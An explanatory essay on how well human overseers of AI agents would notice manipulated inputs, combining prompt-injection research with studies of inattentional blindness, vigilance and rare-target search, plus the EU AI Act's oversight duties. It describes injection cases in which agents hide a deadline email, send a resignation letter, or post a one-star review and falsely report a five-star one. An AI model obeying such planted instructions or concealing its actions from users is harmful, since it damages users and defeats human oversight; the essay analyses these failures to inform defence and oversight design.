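# Would human overseers notice manipulated inputs to AI systems?

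## What overseers are asked to catch

An overseer of an AI system is a person who watches, approves or reviews what the system reads or does and has the power to stop it. Developers and lawmakers rely on overseers to protect against, among other things, manipulated inputs, which are content that someone has placed or altered to make an AI system behave wrongly. The problem has become more pressing with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as clicking, running commands or sending email. An agent that misreads a web page can send money, while a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Much of the planted content is visible on the overseer's screen. Evidence on how often people notice such things comes from psychology laboratories, radiology, airports and email security, as well as from work with AI agents.

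*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario built for a public attack competition, in which a user asks an AI agent to check their email for urgent messages. The inbox holds a notice about a critical deadline and, near it, what looks like a marketing email. An attacker has written instructions in the marketing email for the agent to mark the deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the agent does both, and the user gets an ordinary-looking summary of the day's mail that omits the deadline notice.

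A prompt injection is a manipulated input containing instructions that the AI system follows as if its user had given them. Some have conspicuous effects. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company found against its own browser agent, using an AI model trained to look for such weaknesses. A planted email directed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

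### What the manipulations look like

Injected text is the plainest form of manipulated input. OpenAI says an agent may encounter it in emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. A person reading along would see a passage that sounds out of place, perhaps a supposed policy notice in the middle of a customer review.

Pop-ups look cruder. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested on-screen boxes containing a short phrase that echoes the user's task, an instruction to click and a button marked "OK". Most people would take them for bad advertising.

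Fine-print attacks put a malicious command in text that looks ordinary. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a long, legalistic privacy policy appear just before the end of an online task. The middle of the policy contained a malicious command, with a plausible reason for collecting the data. The command was visible to anyone who read the whole policy.

Poisoned documents are files the agent consults for its work. In one of the competition's coding scenarios, the planted line was in a comment in a build file, the text file that controls how a program is built. To a programmer glancing at it, the line would look like a recommended maintenance step.

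Altered images either contain legible words or are changed so slightly that a person sees only the original picture, however closely they look.

Hidden text poses the same difficulty. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, gives the example of commands in a web page that are invisible to the human eye. It would be unfair to blame an overseer for missing those. A manipulation is visible if the overseer can see the planted content or its effect on screen. The effect counts because a hidden instruction, such as white text on a white page, may be undetectable but still produce something the overseer can see, such as a resignation letter addressed to the chief executive.

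Attackers do not always disguise their text. In the competition, automatic labelling classed only about 9% of attempts as encoded, invisible or otherwise disguised text. That figure is weak evidence of how often real attackers use disguise, since the rules did not reward fooling a person who read the input. But it does show that undisguised text was enough to defeat the models.

### Where the overseer stands

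What an overseer can catch depends on when they look. Some overseers approve actions one at a time. OpenAI often has its agents ask for confirmation before important steps, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and advises users to review the details. The request shows the proposed action, including the recipient, message or amount, but doesn't necessarily show the passage that led the agent to propose it. A user asked to approve the resignation letter would be well placed to catch the problem, because the letter itself is the anomaly. The missing deadline would be harder to catch this way. Marking a message as read is trivial and may never trigger a request, and a user who did see the request would need to know what the message said to have a reason to object.

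Other overseers watch the agent live. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI offers a "Watch Mode", meant to keep users aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites. A live watcher has the best chance of seeing the planted content, such as the marketing email or the pop-up, but only while it is on the agent's screen.

The remaining position is review after the fact, usually of the agent's own summary, but a manipulated agent may leave the manipulation out or misdescribe it. In one competition scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and planted text instructed the assistant to post one star and tell the user that the five-star review had gone up. Most interfaces also keep a log of every step, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that such logs are too long and complicated to inspect effectively and that users tend to see only the final response. Both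 points are plausible, but the competition did not test them because it involved no users.

The competition did measure whether an attack could be hidden from someone reading the agent's final response. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In 34 of the scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of the action or the injection. In the other seven, the harmful action alone was enough. A program checked the action, and a language model then scored the reply where concealment was required. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Stronger models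 have since replaced those tested.

The models did not always conceal the harmful action. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried it out, its reply also passed the scoring in about 53% of cases, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. The replies that failed may not all have revealed the action, because some scenarios also required a convincing false explanation, and a reply could fail for that reason alone. Still, a reviewer who reads only summaries would sometimes have seen a sign that something was wrong. Because a language model judged the replies, it is unknown whether a person would have noticed.

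### The assumption that people would notice

Much of the research on visible attacks assumes that a human would recognize them. For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client, each with a malicious instruction displayed on the page. On certain platforms, the attacks succeeded in up to 51% of cases against agents that control a whole computer and up to 100% against agents confined to a browser. They write that such attacks are "typically easy for humans to detect". Zhang and colleagues tested pop-ups that agents clicked 86% of the time on average, and write that human users "would typically recognize and ignore" them.

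Neither claim is backed by a test. Cao and colleagues state that their work involved no human subjects. In their setting, the user hands over the task and walks away, so human detection did not affect the results. They concede in an appendix that real users may see the messages and intervene. Zhang and colleagues report no experiment with people in their main text, and appeal instead to general experience that practised users can spot suspicious content and rarely obey unverified pop-ups. Yet in their conclusion they note that people need training to recognise phishing emails, and they end by asking humans to oversee agents carefully, a recommendation that depends on the untested assumption.

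The assumption is probably right for someone who looks straight at a pop-up with nothing else to do. But an overseer is usually following a task, and some manipulations fit the task well. On the email pages of VPI-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97% of cases when the user had asked for replies to messages, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to the malicious task's resemblance to replying, which already involves composing and sending messages. A planted request that the agent treats as part of its job may well look like part of the job to the person watching.

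The human part of the fine-print study comes closest to a check. Chen and colleagues recruited 39 people online, gave each an invented identity and had them complete six tasks on the same doctored pages that the agents had faced. They explicitly prompted participants to avoid privacy violations. All but one accepted the malicious privacy policy, and about 90% accepted it and then entered sensitive information that the task did not require. People also typed unneeded private details into planted form fields in 74% of cases, while only 10% fell for a link that repeatedly froze the page. For a paid membership that the page had switched on in advance, the paper gives two irreconcilable figures, 36% in the text and 77% in a table, so that result is best left aside.

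These people were doing the tasks themselves, not supervising an agent. The private details belonged to a fictional person, and most people routinely accept policies without reading them. The result therefore shows that people can fail to examine visible text, but not whether they would have recognised the command if they had reached it.

### Five steps to a catch

That distinction between examining and recognising matters enough to set out in full. For an overseer to catch a manipulation, five things have to happen in order. In the email case, the marketing message or its effect must be shown on the screen. The overseer must look at it. They must notice the odd passage, and not merely have it in front of their eyes. They must recognise it as wrong, when it might have been a clumsy template or a legitimate rule. Then they must act, by refusing the request, stopping the agent or reporting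 the problem. Because each step presupposes the one before it, the catch rate, the share of real or planted problems that the overseer stops or reports, is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catch) = P(shown) × P(looked at, if shown) × P(noticed, if looked at) × P(recognised, if noticed) × P(acted on, if recognised)

Suppose a careful overseer with a good interface succeeds at each of the five steps 90% of the time. The overseer would then stop 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of manipulations, and about four in ten would get through. The steps don't have to be independent for this calculation to work, because each probability already assumes success at the earlier steps. But all five probabilities must come from the same people in the same situation, so multiplying a noticing rate from one laboratory by an action rate from another can only illustrate the effect, not estimate its size.

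The overall catch rate is the product of the success rates at five steps, so it can't exceed the lowest of them. If a summary shows a sign of the manipulation in only 20% of cases, even a perfectly vigilant reader will catch at most 20%. If all five steps succeed 90% of the time, perfecting one raises the total only from 59% to 66%. One experiment found a catch rate of about 14% for planted dangerous commands. That could result from five steps at roughly 67% each or from four perfect steps and one very bad one, and the two situations call for different remedies.

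An overseer may get more than one chance to notice a manipulation, for instance when the planted email appears first and the strange outgoing letter later. With two independent chances, each with a 59% probability of success, the overseer would notice at least once 83% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because whatever distracted the overseer the first time may still be distracting them the second.

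### Hits, misses and false alarms

A catch rate alone can mislead, because an overseer who refuses everything catches every attack but gets no work done. Signal detection theory, the standard way of scoring such judgments, counts two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. Stopping a manipulated item is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Stopping a harmless item is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the same as the catch rate, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless items that the overseer stops.

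From these two rates come two further measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well observers tell harmful items from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they say yes. A d′ of zero means they do no better than guessing. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they require before calling an item harmful, and positive values mean they are reluctant to do so. Both formulas assume that the evidence for harmful and for harmless items follows bell curves of equal width.

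Suppose two overseers each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Ana stops 84 of the harmful ones and 16 of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Ben stops 50 harmful ones and 2 harmless ones, which also gives a d′ of about 2, but a c of about 1. Ben misses 50 attacks and Ana misses 16, yet they are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ben misses more because he wants more evidence before he stops a request. He may have good reason to, because if only one request in a thousand were harmful, Ana would stop about 160 harmless requests in every thousand, and Ben about 20.

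Training people to recognise attacks is meant to raise d′, while telling them to be more suspicious may only shift c. A study needs harmless items as well as harmful ones to tell these effects apart. Every page that participants saw in the fine-print experiment contained an attack, so it can't provide a false alarm rate.

### What European law expects

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware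 of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, the law also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

These duties correspond fairly well to the later steps of catching a manipulated input, and the clause on interface tools concerns what the system shows. Article 14 does not set a catch rate for overseers, however, or require testing against one. It calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An overseer who is aware of the bias may still have to work with a poorly designed screen under time pressure.

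None of this is binding yet. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports that the starting date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite delays in preparing the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply.

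## Laboratory experiments on unexpected things in plain view

People can look straight at an object and fail to notice it because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, mostly by giving viewers a demanding task and adding something unannounced to the display. To catch a manipulated input, an overseer has to notice what is already on the screen, and the experiments mainly concern that step.

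Mack and Rock used a simple display. On each trial a cross appeared briefly, and the viewer judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial a small object appeared with the cross, and the experimenters then asked whether the viewer had seen anything else. Later they hinted that something might appear, and finally they told viewers to ignore the cross and look for the extra object. Viewers typically saw it once they were looking for it, so poor eyesight can't explain the earlier misses. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports that about 25% of viewers missed the object when they were looking at the cross and the object appeared slightly to one side. About 75% missed it when it appeared exactly where they were looking but their attention was on a cross off to the side.

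### The gorilla experiment

Simons and Chabris tested whether people would also miss a longer, more lifelike event. They filmed two teams of three players, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs for 75 seconds, and had viewers count one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a full gorilla suit walked through the game, staying in view for five seconds. Everyone was solid in some films and see-through in others, to imitate experiments that Neisser and colleagues had run in the 1970s with see-through figures.

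Afterwards the viewers answered four increasingly pointed questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Of 192 viewers, 46% missed the event. Even with solid figures, 33% missed it. Only one person who failed to report the event at the first question reported it at a later one. Noticing the event had little to do with how accurately people counted, so those who noticed it had not done so by neglecting their counting.

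Those who missed it were busy. In Neisser's work, people who watched the film without a task always noticed the umbrella woman.

### What makes people notice

Fewer viewers noticed the event when the task was harder. The share fell from 64% among those who kept one total of all passes to 45% among those who counted bounced and thrown passes separately. Most of that drop came from the see-through films. With solid figures the rates were 71% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance, so there is only weak evidence that workload matters in natural-looking scenes. Practice seems to help viewers notice, since only 6 of Neisser's 28 first-time viewers (21%) reported the umbrella woman, compared with 48% of viewers who had already done the task on two similar trials.

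Which team viewers followed made a larger difference. Among those following the black team, 58% noticed the gorilla, which was also black, compared with 27% of those following the white team. The umbrella woman wore pale colours that matched neither team, and the two groups noticed her about equally often.

In 2001 and 2005, Most and colleagues isolated this effect with simpler displays. Viewers watched moving black and white letter shapes and counted how often some of them crossed a line. When an unexpected shape drifted through, viewers noticed it more often the more it resembled the shapes they were following. The features a person's attention is tuned to for a task are called an attentional set. In one experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), viewers counted the bounces of either black or white squares. About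 29% failed to report an unexpected shape in the colour they were following, compared with about 87% when the shape was in the other colour.

Attentional sets can also form around meaning, which is closer to how an overseer reads text. *Setting sights higher* (Most, 2013) found that people can tune their attention to a category of things, and that this changes what they notice. An overseer checking delivery dates might therefore notice a planted line about delivery but miss one about passwords.

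Overseers may therefore miss planted text that is unlike their task. They are more likely to notice planted text that resembles the task, but also more likely to accept it as legitimate. The gorilla films did not have this difficulty, because anyone who noticed the gorilla could tell it was not one of the basketball players.

People do notice some meaningful things even when these are irrelevant to their task. Mack and Rock found that people usually notice their own name or a smiley face, though not their name with one letter changed. Ding, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Are Familiar Objects More Likely to Be Noticed in an Inattentional Blindness Task?*, confirmed that people notice upright schematic faces more often than inverted or scrambled ones. However, a prompt injection is addressed to the AI agent and need not contain anything that attracts a person's attention in this way.

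In Mack and Rock's displays, people were more likely to notice objects inside the area they were attending to. But people can still miss an object close to the focus of their attention. The gorilla crossed the path of the ball and the players more than once, and many viewers who were tracking them didn't notice it.

Expectation helps too, provided that people expect the right thing. In *The visible gorilla*, Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues (2023) showed the original gorilla video to people online. Of those counting the white team's passes, 63% noticed the gorilla, as did 92% of those counting the black team's. Wallisch and colleagues attribute these high rates to the video's fame, which makes naive viewers hard to find. They use original rates of 8% and 67% for comparison, but those come from the see-through version with the easier count. The rates for the solid version were 42% and 83%,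 so the increase that fame would have to explain is smaller. Even though the video is so well known, more than a third of the people following the white team missed the gorilla.

In 2010 Simons made a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who expected the gorilla. They were so focused on it that they missed other unexpected events, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla*. Overseers who have learned to look for one kind of attack could similarly miss another.

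### Why a conspicuous object can still go unnoticed

Even a glaring manipulation may go unnoticed, because whether people notice an object in a picture depends on what they are using the picture for as well as how much the object stands out. Simons and Chabris showed 12 viewers a gorilla that stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, staying in view for nine seconds. Only half noticed it, about the same as for the ordinary gorilla. That sample is tiny, but Nartker and colleagues had thousands of viewers follow white squares while a bright orange or green shape, unlike anything else on the display, crossed it for five seconds. About 29% said they had noticed nothing new.

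Fast motion is the best-supported exception. Wallisch and colleagues asked people to count how often dots of one colour crossed a line while an unexpected black object moved across the screen. When people were counting white dots and the object moved at the dots' speed, 21% noticed it. At eight times that speed, 75% did, even though the object was visible for less than a second instead of six seconds. In a harder version with about 2,000 people, the corresponding rates for an object that didn't match the counted colour were 9% and 48%, so about half of the viewers still missed the fastest object.

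An earlier paper, Kreitz (2015), *Inattentional blindness is influenced by exposure time not motion speed*, reached the opposite conclusion. Wallisch and colleagues reply that its unexpected object moved only 1.6 times as fast as the objects people were tracking, and that speed has little effect below about twice the speed of the surrounding objects. Their own data fit that explanation. The claim about exposure time is also in doubt. In three experiments with about 1,500 people in all, Wood and Simons (2019), *Now or never*, found that people who noticed the unexpected object did so soon after it appeared, and that doubling or tripling its time on screen barely changed how many noticed it.

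Speed doesn't make injected text more noticeable, because the text stays still or scrolls with the rest of the page. A pop-up is more likely to attract attention, since things that appear suddenly tend to be noticed. But when an agent moves quickly from page to page, everything on the screen appears suddenly, so a pop-up may lose much of that advantage.

### Adverts and boilerplate

Research on web pages comes closer to what overseers see. Benway and Lane described "banner blindness" in 1998, after finding that people searching a website often missed the links that designers had made most prominent. In controlled experiments for Benway's thesis, *Banner blindness*, users rarely noticed a banner unless they had to click it to complete their task. They missed banners more often when the banners were high on the page, away from the other links, and animation didn't help. They also missed plain-text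 banners that looked nothing like adverts. In a list of search results, a brightly coloured background behind one item did attract users, but very large text made them slightly more likely to overlook the item.

Eye tracking suggests that people often avoid adverts without looking at them directly. The review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* describes an early experiment by Drèze and Hussherr, whose participants looked at just under half of the banners shown, fewer than the banners' size and position would predict. Drèze and Hussherr concluded that people recognised banners in their peripheral vision and avoided looking at them. Only 46.9% of participants remembered seeing any banner, and participants couldn't tell the adverts they had been shown from ones they hadn't. This differs from missing the gorilla, because some viewers looked directly at the gorilla and still missed it.

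Location also affects whether people notice text. Owens, Chaparro and Palmer found in *Text Advertising Blindness* (2011) that people missed information in text adverts more often when the adverts were on the right of a page than when they were at the top. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Online advertisement*, people looked longer at banners close to the main text than at those further away. Owens, Palmer and Chaparro (2014) warn that breaking the usual layout by moving adverts to unusual places to draw attention may make people overlook them even more.

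People don't screen out adverts entirely. Usability News cites a 1999 market research result in which 40% of people recalled a static banner immediately after seeing it, nearly the same as the 41% who recalled a 30-second television commercial. Such figures measure memory for advertising, and nobody in these experiments was looking for an attack. But they do suggest that a large share of people who are busy with something else will pass over planted content that looks like an advert.

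For someone using the web alone, that habit is harmless and even protective. But when someone oversees an AI agent, the agent reads the same content. If the overseer ignores a pop-up and the agent clicks it, the attack succeeds. The same goes for a planted marketing email or privacy policy.

Careful reading is not complete protection either. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) gives a repeated word in a carefully proofread email as an example of looking and failing to see.

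### Do people see more than they say?

Nearly all of the laboratory figures above depend on asking people whether they noticed anything and assuming that those who answer "no" didn't see it. Nartker and colleagues (2025) challenge that assumption with five experiments on more than 25,000 people. They argue that some viewers may see something faintly and still answer "no", perhaps because they are unsure whether it counted as unusual or worry that mentioning it would suggest they had neglected the task.

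The first experiment used Mack and Rock's cross, with a red line appearing at one side of the display on the fourth trial. Of 374 people, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them that there had been a red line and asked whether it was on the left or the right. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing answered correctly more often than chance.

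The researchers also put the usual question to some viewers who had been shown nothing extra, which earlier work had not done, to find out whether people lean towards "no". In the experiment with the orange and green shapes, 71% of people who were shown a shape said yes, compared with about 7% of those who weren't. Each person can be surprised only once, so the calculation treats everyone's answers as if they came from a single observer. It gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 and a criterion (c) of 0.45, meaning people could tell the two situations apart fairly well but were reluctant to say yes.

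The same formulas can be used to calculate the size of that reluctance. If viewers had been just as sensitive but had no bias toward answering yes or no, about 84% would have reported the shape instead of 71%, and false alarms would have risen from 7% to 16%. In the experiment with black and white shapes, where reluctance was stronger, reports would have risen from 43% to about 75%, and false alarms from about 6% to 25%. These are calculations from a simple model, but they suggest that a good part of the apparent blindness could be caution about answering yes.

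The people who said "no" often had very little information about the unexpected object. For the orange and green shapes, their sensitivity was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape. An unbiased observer with those sensitivities would be right about 52% of the time on colour and 55% on shape. The people who said "no" did no better than chance at identifying which side the shape had been on. Nartker and colleagues favour the view that inattention weakens awareness without abolishing it, but they accept that the correct answers might reflect unconscious processing.

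Another possibility is that people see the object clearly and forget it at once. Simons and Chabris think this is unlikely. They cite an experiment in which Becklen and Cervone stopped the film while the umbrella woman was still halfway across the court. Only 7% of viewers reported her, fewer than when the film continued. But that result, too, depends on what people were willing to report.

This dispute matters for theories of consciousness, but oversight depends on whether the person speaks up. An overseer who has a faint impression of something odd and carries on lets the manipulation through, just like one who saw nothing. Nobody tells the overseer that the page contained an extra instruction and asks which side it was on. Reluctance to speak up is also understandable at work, where stopping an agent over a vague impression takes time and may look foolish. The dispute does affect the choice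 of remedy. If some overseers half-see manipulations and keep quiet, encouraging them to report weak suspicions would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms.

### From the laboratory to the overseer's screen

These experiments resemble an overseer's situation in that someone is following one thing closely when something unannounced appears in view. The results are not confined to students and online volunteers. Simons and Chabris mention a flight simulator experiment in which some pilots, landing using a display projected on the windshield, failed to notice a plane blocking the runway. Radiologists have also missed an image of a gorilla inserted into a lung scan.

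These percentages can't be applied directly to overseers. If half of viewers miss a gorilla that appears once, a given overseer wouldn't necessarily miss half of a hundred manipulations. In an early experiment by Neisser and Becklen, people who noticed one odd event were more likely to notice later ones. But researchers have also produced the blindness repeatedly in the same people within one session, by giving them the wrong idea of what to expect. It may also be hard to select overseers who would notice more. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* found that people's ability to suppress known distractions didn't predict whether they would notice an unexpected object.

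Most participants also had no reason to look for anything odd, whereas overseers may have been warned about attacks and told to watch for them. Overseers should therefore notice more than the participants did, though perhaps not much more when they are concentrating on the task, as many users of AI agents are. They can also often pause or scroll back, which viewers of a film couldn't do, but they will do so only if something has already caught their attention.

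The short clips also make people look more observant than they would be as overseers in other ways. Viewers count passes for only 75 seconds, whereas an overseer might watch an agent for a whole afternoon without an attack. Viewers can also recognise a gorilla at a glance, but an overseer has to read a planted sentence to tell it apart from the text around it.

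## Laboratory experiments on rare targets, long watches and reliable machines

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate this decline, now called the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found that people also miss more targets when targets are rare, and check a machine less carefully when it has been reliable. An overseer of an AI agent may well face all three problems at once.

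### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth published his best-known experiment in 1948. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand, one step every second. Participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo as about 12 per half-hour, so at most about 1% of the movements were skips.

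People missed more skips after the first half-hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10%, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with many different tasks, at least half of the eventual loss typically came within the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also varied the conditions. People who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour of watching recovered completely. Another group did worse overall because they had to wait for a telephone call while they watched. But when the call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, their performance rose sharply. A further group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone. Mackworth told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more skips, but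 this made no difference.

The group with the danger zone is the most similar to overseers who know that web pages may contain attacks. Advance warning did not keep that group alert, but an interruption or a rest did help.

### What changes during a watch

The event rate is the number of things per minute, harmful or harmless, that a watcher has to inspect. When it rises, people detect fewer targets and their performance tends to fall faster, even if the share of targets stays the same.

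Memory can matter too. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman. Some listeners had to pick out a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could do without remembering earlier sounds. Others had to notice when a repeated tone was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Only listeners who had the memory task and heard the sounds at a fast rate became less able to tell targets from other sounds as the session went on.

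An overseer who compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for an hour ago also relies on memory, and a fast agent raises the event rate. However, this combination may impair detection less with text than with tones. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with a moderate median effect of 0.55. A higher event rate made the fall much steeper when people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, but made little difference when they compared letters or digits with one.

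Researchers even dispute whether sensitivity falls. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise hardly any false alarms. If watchers become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms can't fall much further, so d′, the measure of sensitivity, drops even if they can see the targets as well as before. Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by having people watch for the names of four-legged animals in a series of words. For some people, the series also included the names of other animals, as lures to draw more false alarms. Judged on the targets and lures alone, these people became more reluctant to respond over time but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate object that Thomson and colleagues ignore much of the older research.

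McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the strength of the targets and compared how 99 young adults responded at the start and end of a watch. By the end, people were less sensitive, more reluctant to respond and more prone to lapses, in which they failed to respond however strong the target was. Other researchers applied the method to a larger dataset and found no loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), a later paper by McCarley and colleagues, also found changes in reluctance and lapses but none in sensitivity. If that pattern holds for oversight, people late in a watch could still recognise a harmful action when they attend to it, but they would be more reluctant to object and would sometimes not be attending.

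These experiments apply better to watching an agent live than to approving its requests, because most use signals that vanish within moments. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Detection should therefore decline less for a request that stays on the screen until someone answers it than for a suspicious page that the agent has already left. However, people supervising AI agents have caught fewer problems as long coding sessions went on.

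### Exhaustion or boredom

Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at spotting targets during a long watch. According to the resource-depletion theory, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. According to the mind-wandering theory, the work is too dull to hold a person's attention, which drifts to other thoughts.

Supporters of depletion point out that people find these tasks demanding. Grier and colleagues (2003), in *The vigilance decrement reflects limitations in effortful attention, not mindlessness*, based their case on ratings of workload and stress. Helton and Warm (2008), in *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, varied how conspicuous the signals were and asked people afterwards what they had been thinking about. Off-task thoughts were related to overall performance but not to how fast it declined. This is some evidence against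 the mind-wandering theory, though a questionnaire at the end can't show whether people's minds wandered more as the task went on.

More recent work favours the other side. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) introduces a set of papers in which Schwartzman and colleagues found that off-task thoughts became more frequent as performance fell, even over short periods. They and, separately, Drody and colleagues also found that greater motivation and interest reduced the decline. If people had simply used up their attention, motivation should not have restored it. Mackworth's telephone message raises the same difficulty for the depletion theory. That theory could still be right if motivated people work harder with the attention they have left. The recovery after a rest fits either theory.

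As a compromise, the resource-control theory assumes that the supply of attention stays constant but that people gradually lose control over where it goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* supports the theory with evidence that vigilance and control decline together. In *Does Depleting Self-Control Result in Poorer Vigilance Performance?*, some participants typed a passage without using the space bar or the letter "e" before a 12-minute watch, which was meant to wear down their self-control. They performed no worse than people who had typed normally, and their performance declined no faster. This result counts against the theory only if such typing tires the kind of control that watching requires.

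Feedback helps people stay vigilant, whichever theory is right. In an 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Klein and Feltmate think that each theory is partly true and that several causes often operate together. Lupiáñez and colleagues hold a similar view.

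Some of the decline may be a reasonable adjustment. People who begin a watch expecting plenty of targets learn that there are few, and so report fewer. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. If so, rarity would lower the catch rate even of someone fresh and attentive.

### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare, using displays somewhat like the X-ray images that airport screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase is called the prevalence effect, and researchers have also found it in professional airport screeners.

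Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key, because after hundreds of displays without a target they were ready to answer "absent" before they had finished looking. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they had 20 young adults look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Half of the participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

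Without that key, people missed 10% of tools when tools were common, 19% at the middle frequency and 31% when they were rare. With it, the miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%. Misses accounted for 94% of the corrections. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity makes people answer too fast but doesn't stop them seeing the target.

That conclusion goes too far. Misses in the group with the key still rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people in the group, the rise could be chance or real. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with simulated baggage searches in which people still missed rare targets more often, even though they could correct their answers. Wolfe and colleagues had also forced people to slow down, which did little to reduce misses, though Fleck and Mitroff suggest that those people may have just waited before starting to search. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence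 effect* (2015) used ordinary searches as well as rapid streams of pictures, which viewers can't end early by pressing a key, and still found evidence of perceptual failures.

Hasty answers therefore explain some misses, probably a larger share in simple, fast tasks. Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per display, and an overseer clicking through routine approvals might go about as fast. An overseer who realises a moment after approving a request that it was wrong can correct the mistake if the agent has only drafted an email, but not if it has sent one.

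### A change in willingness

Rarity mainly makes people less willing to say that a target is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was much stricter (by 1.80 standard deviations), but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, barely differed (0.13, which could easily be chance). The shift in criterion was no less reliable among professionals than among novices. Its size is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis.

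Fleck and Mitroff's figures show the same pattern. For the people who couldn't correct their answers, the hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4. These are rough calculations from group averages, and the last one depends on only about six false alarms.

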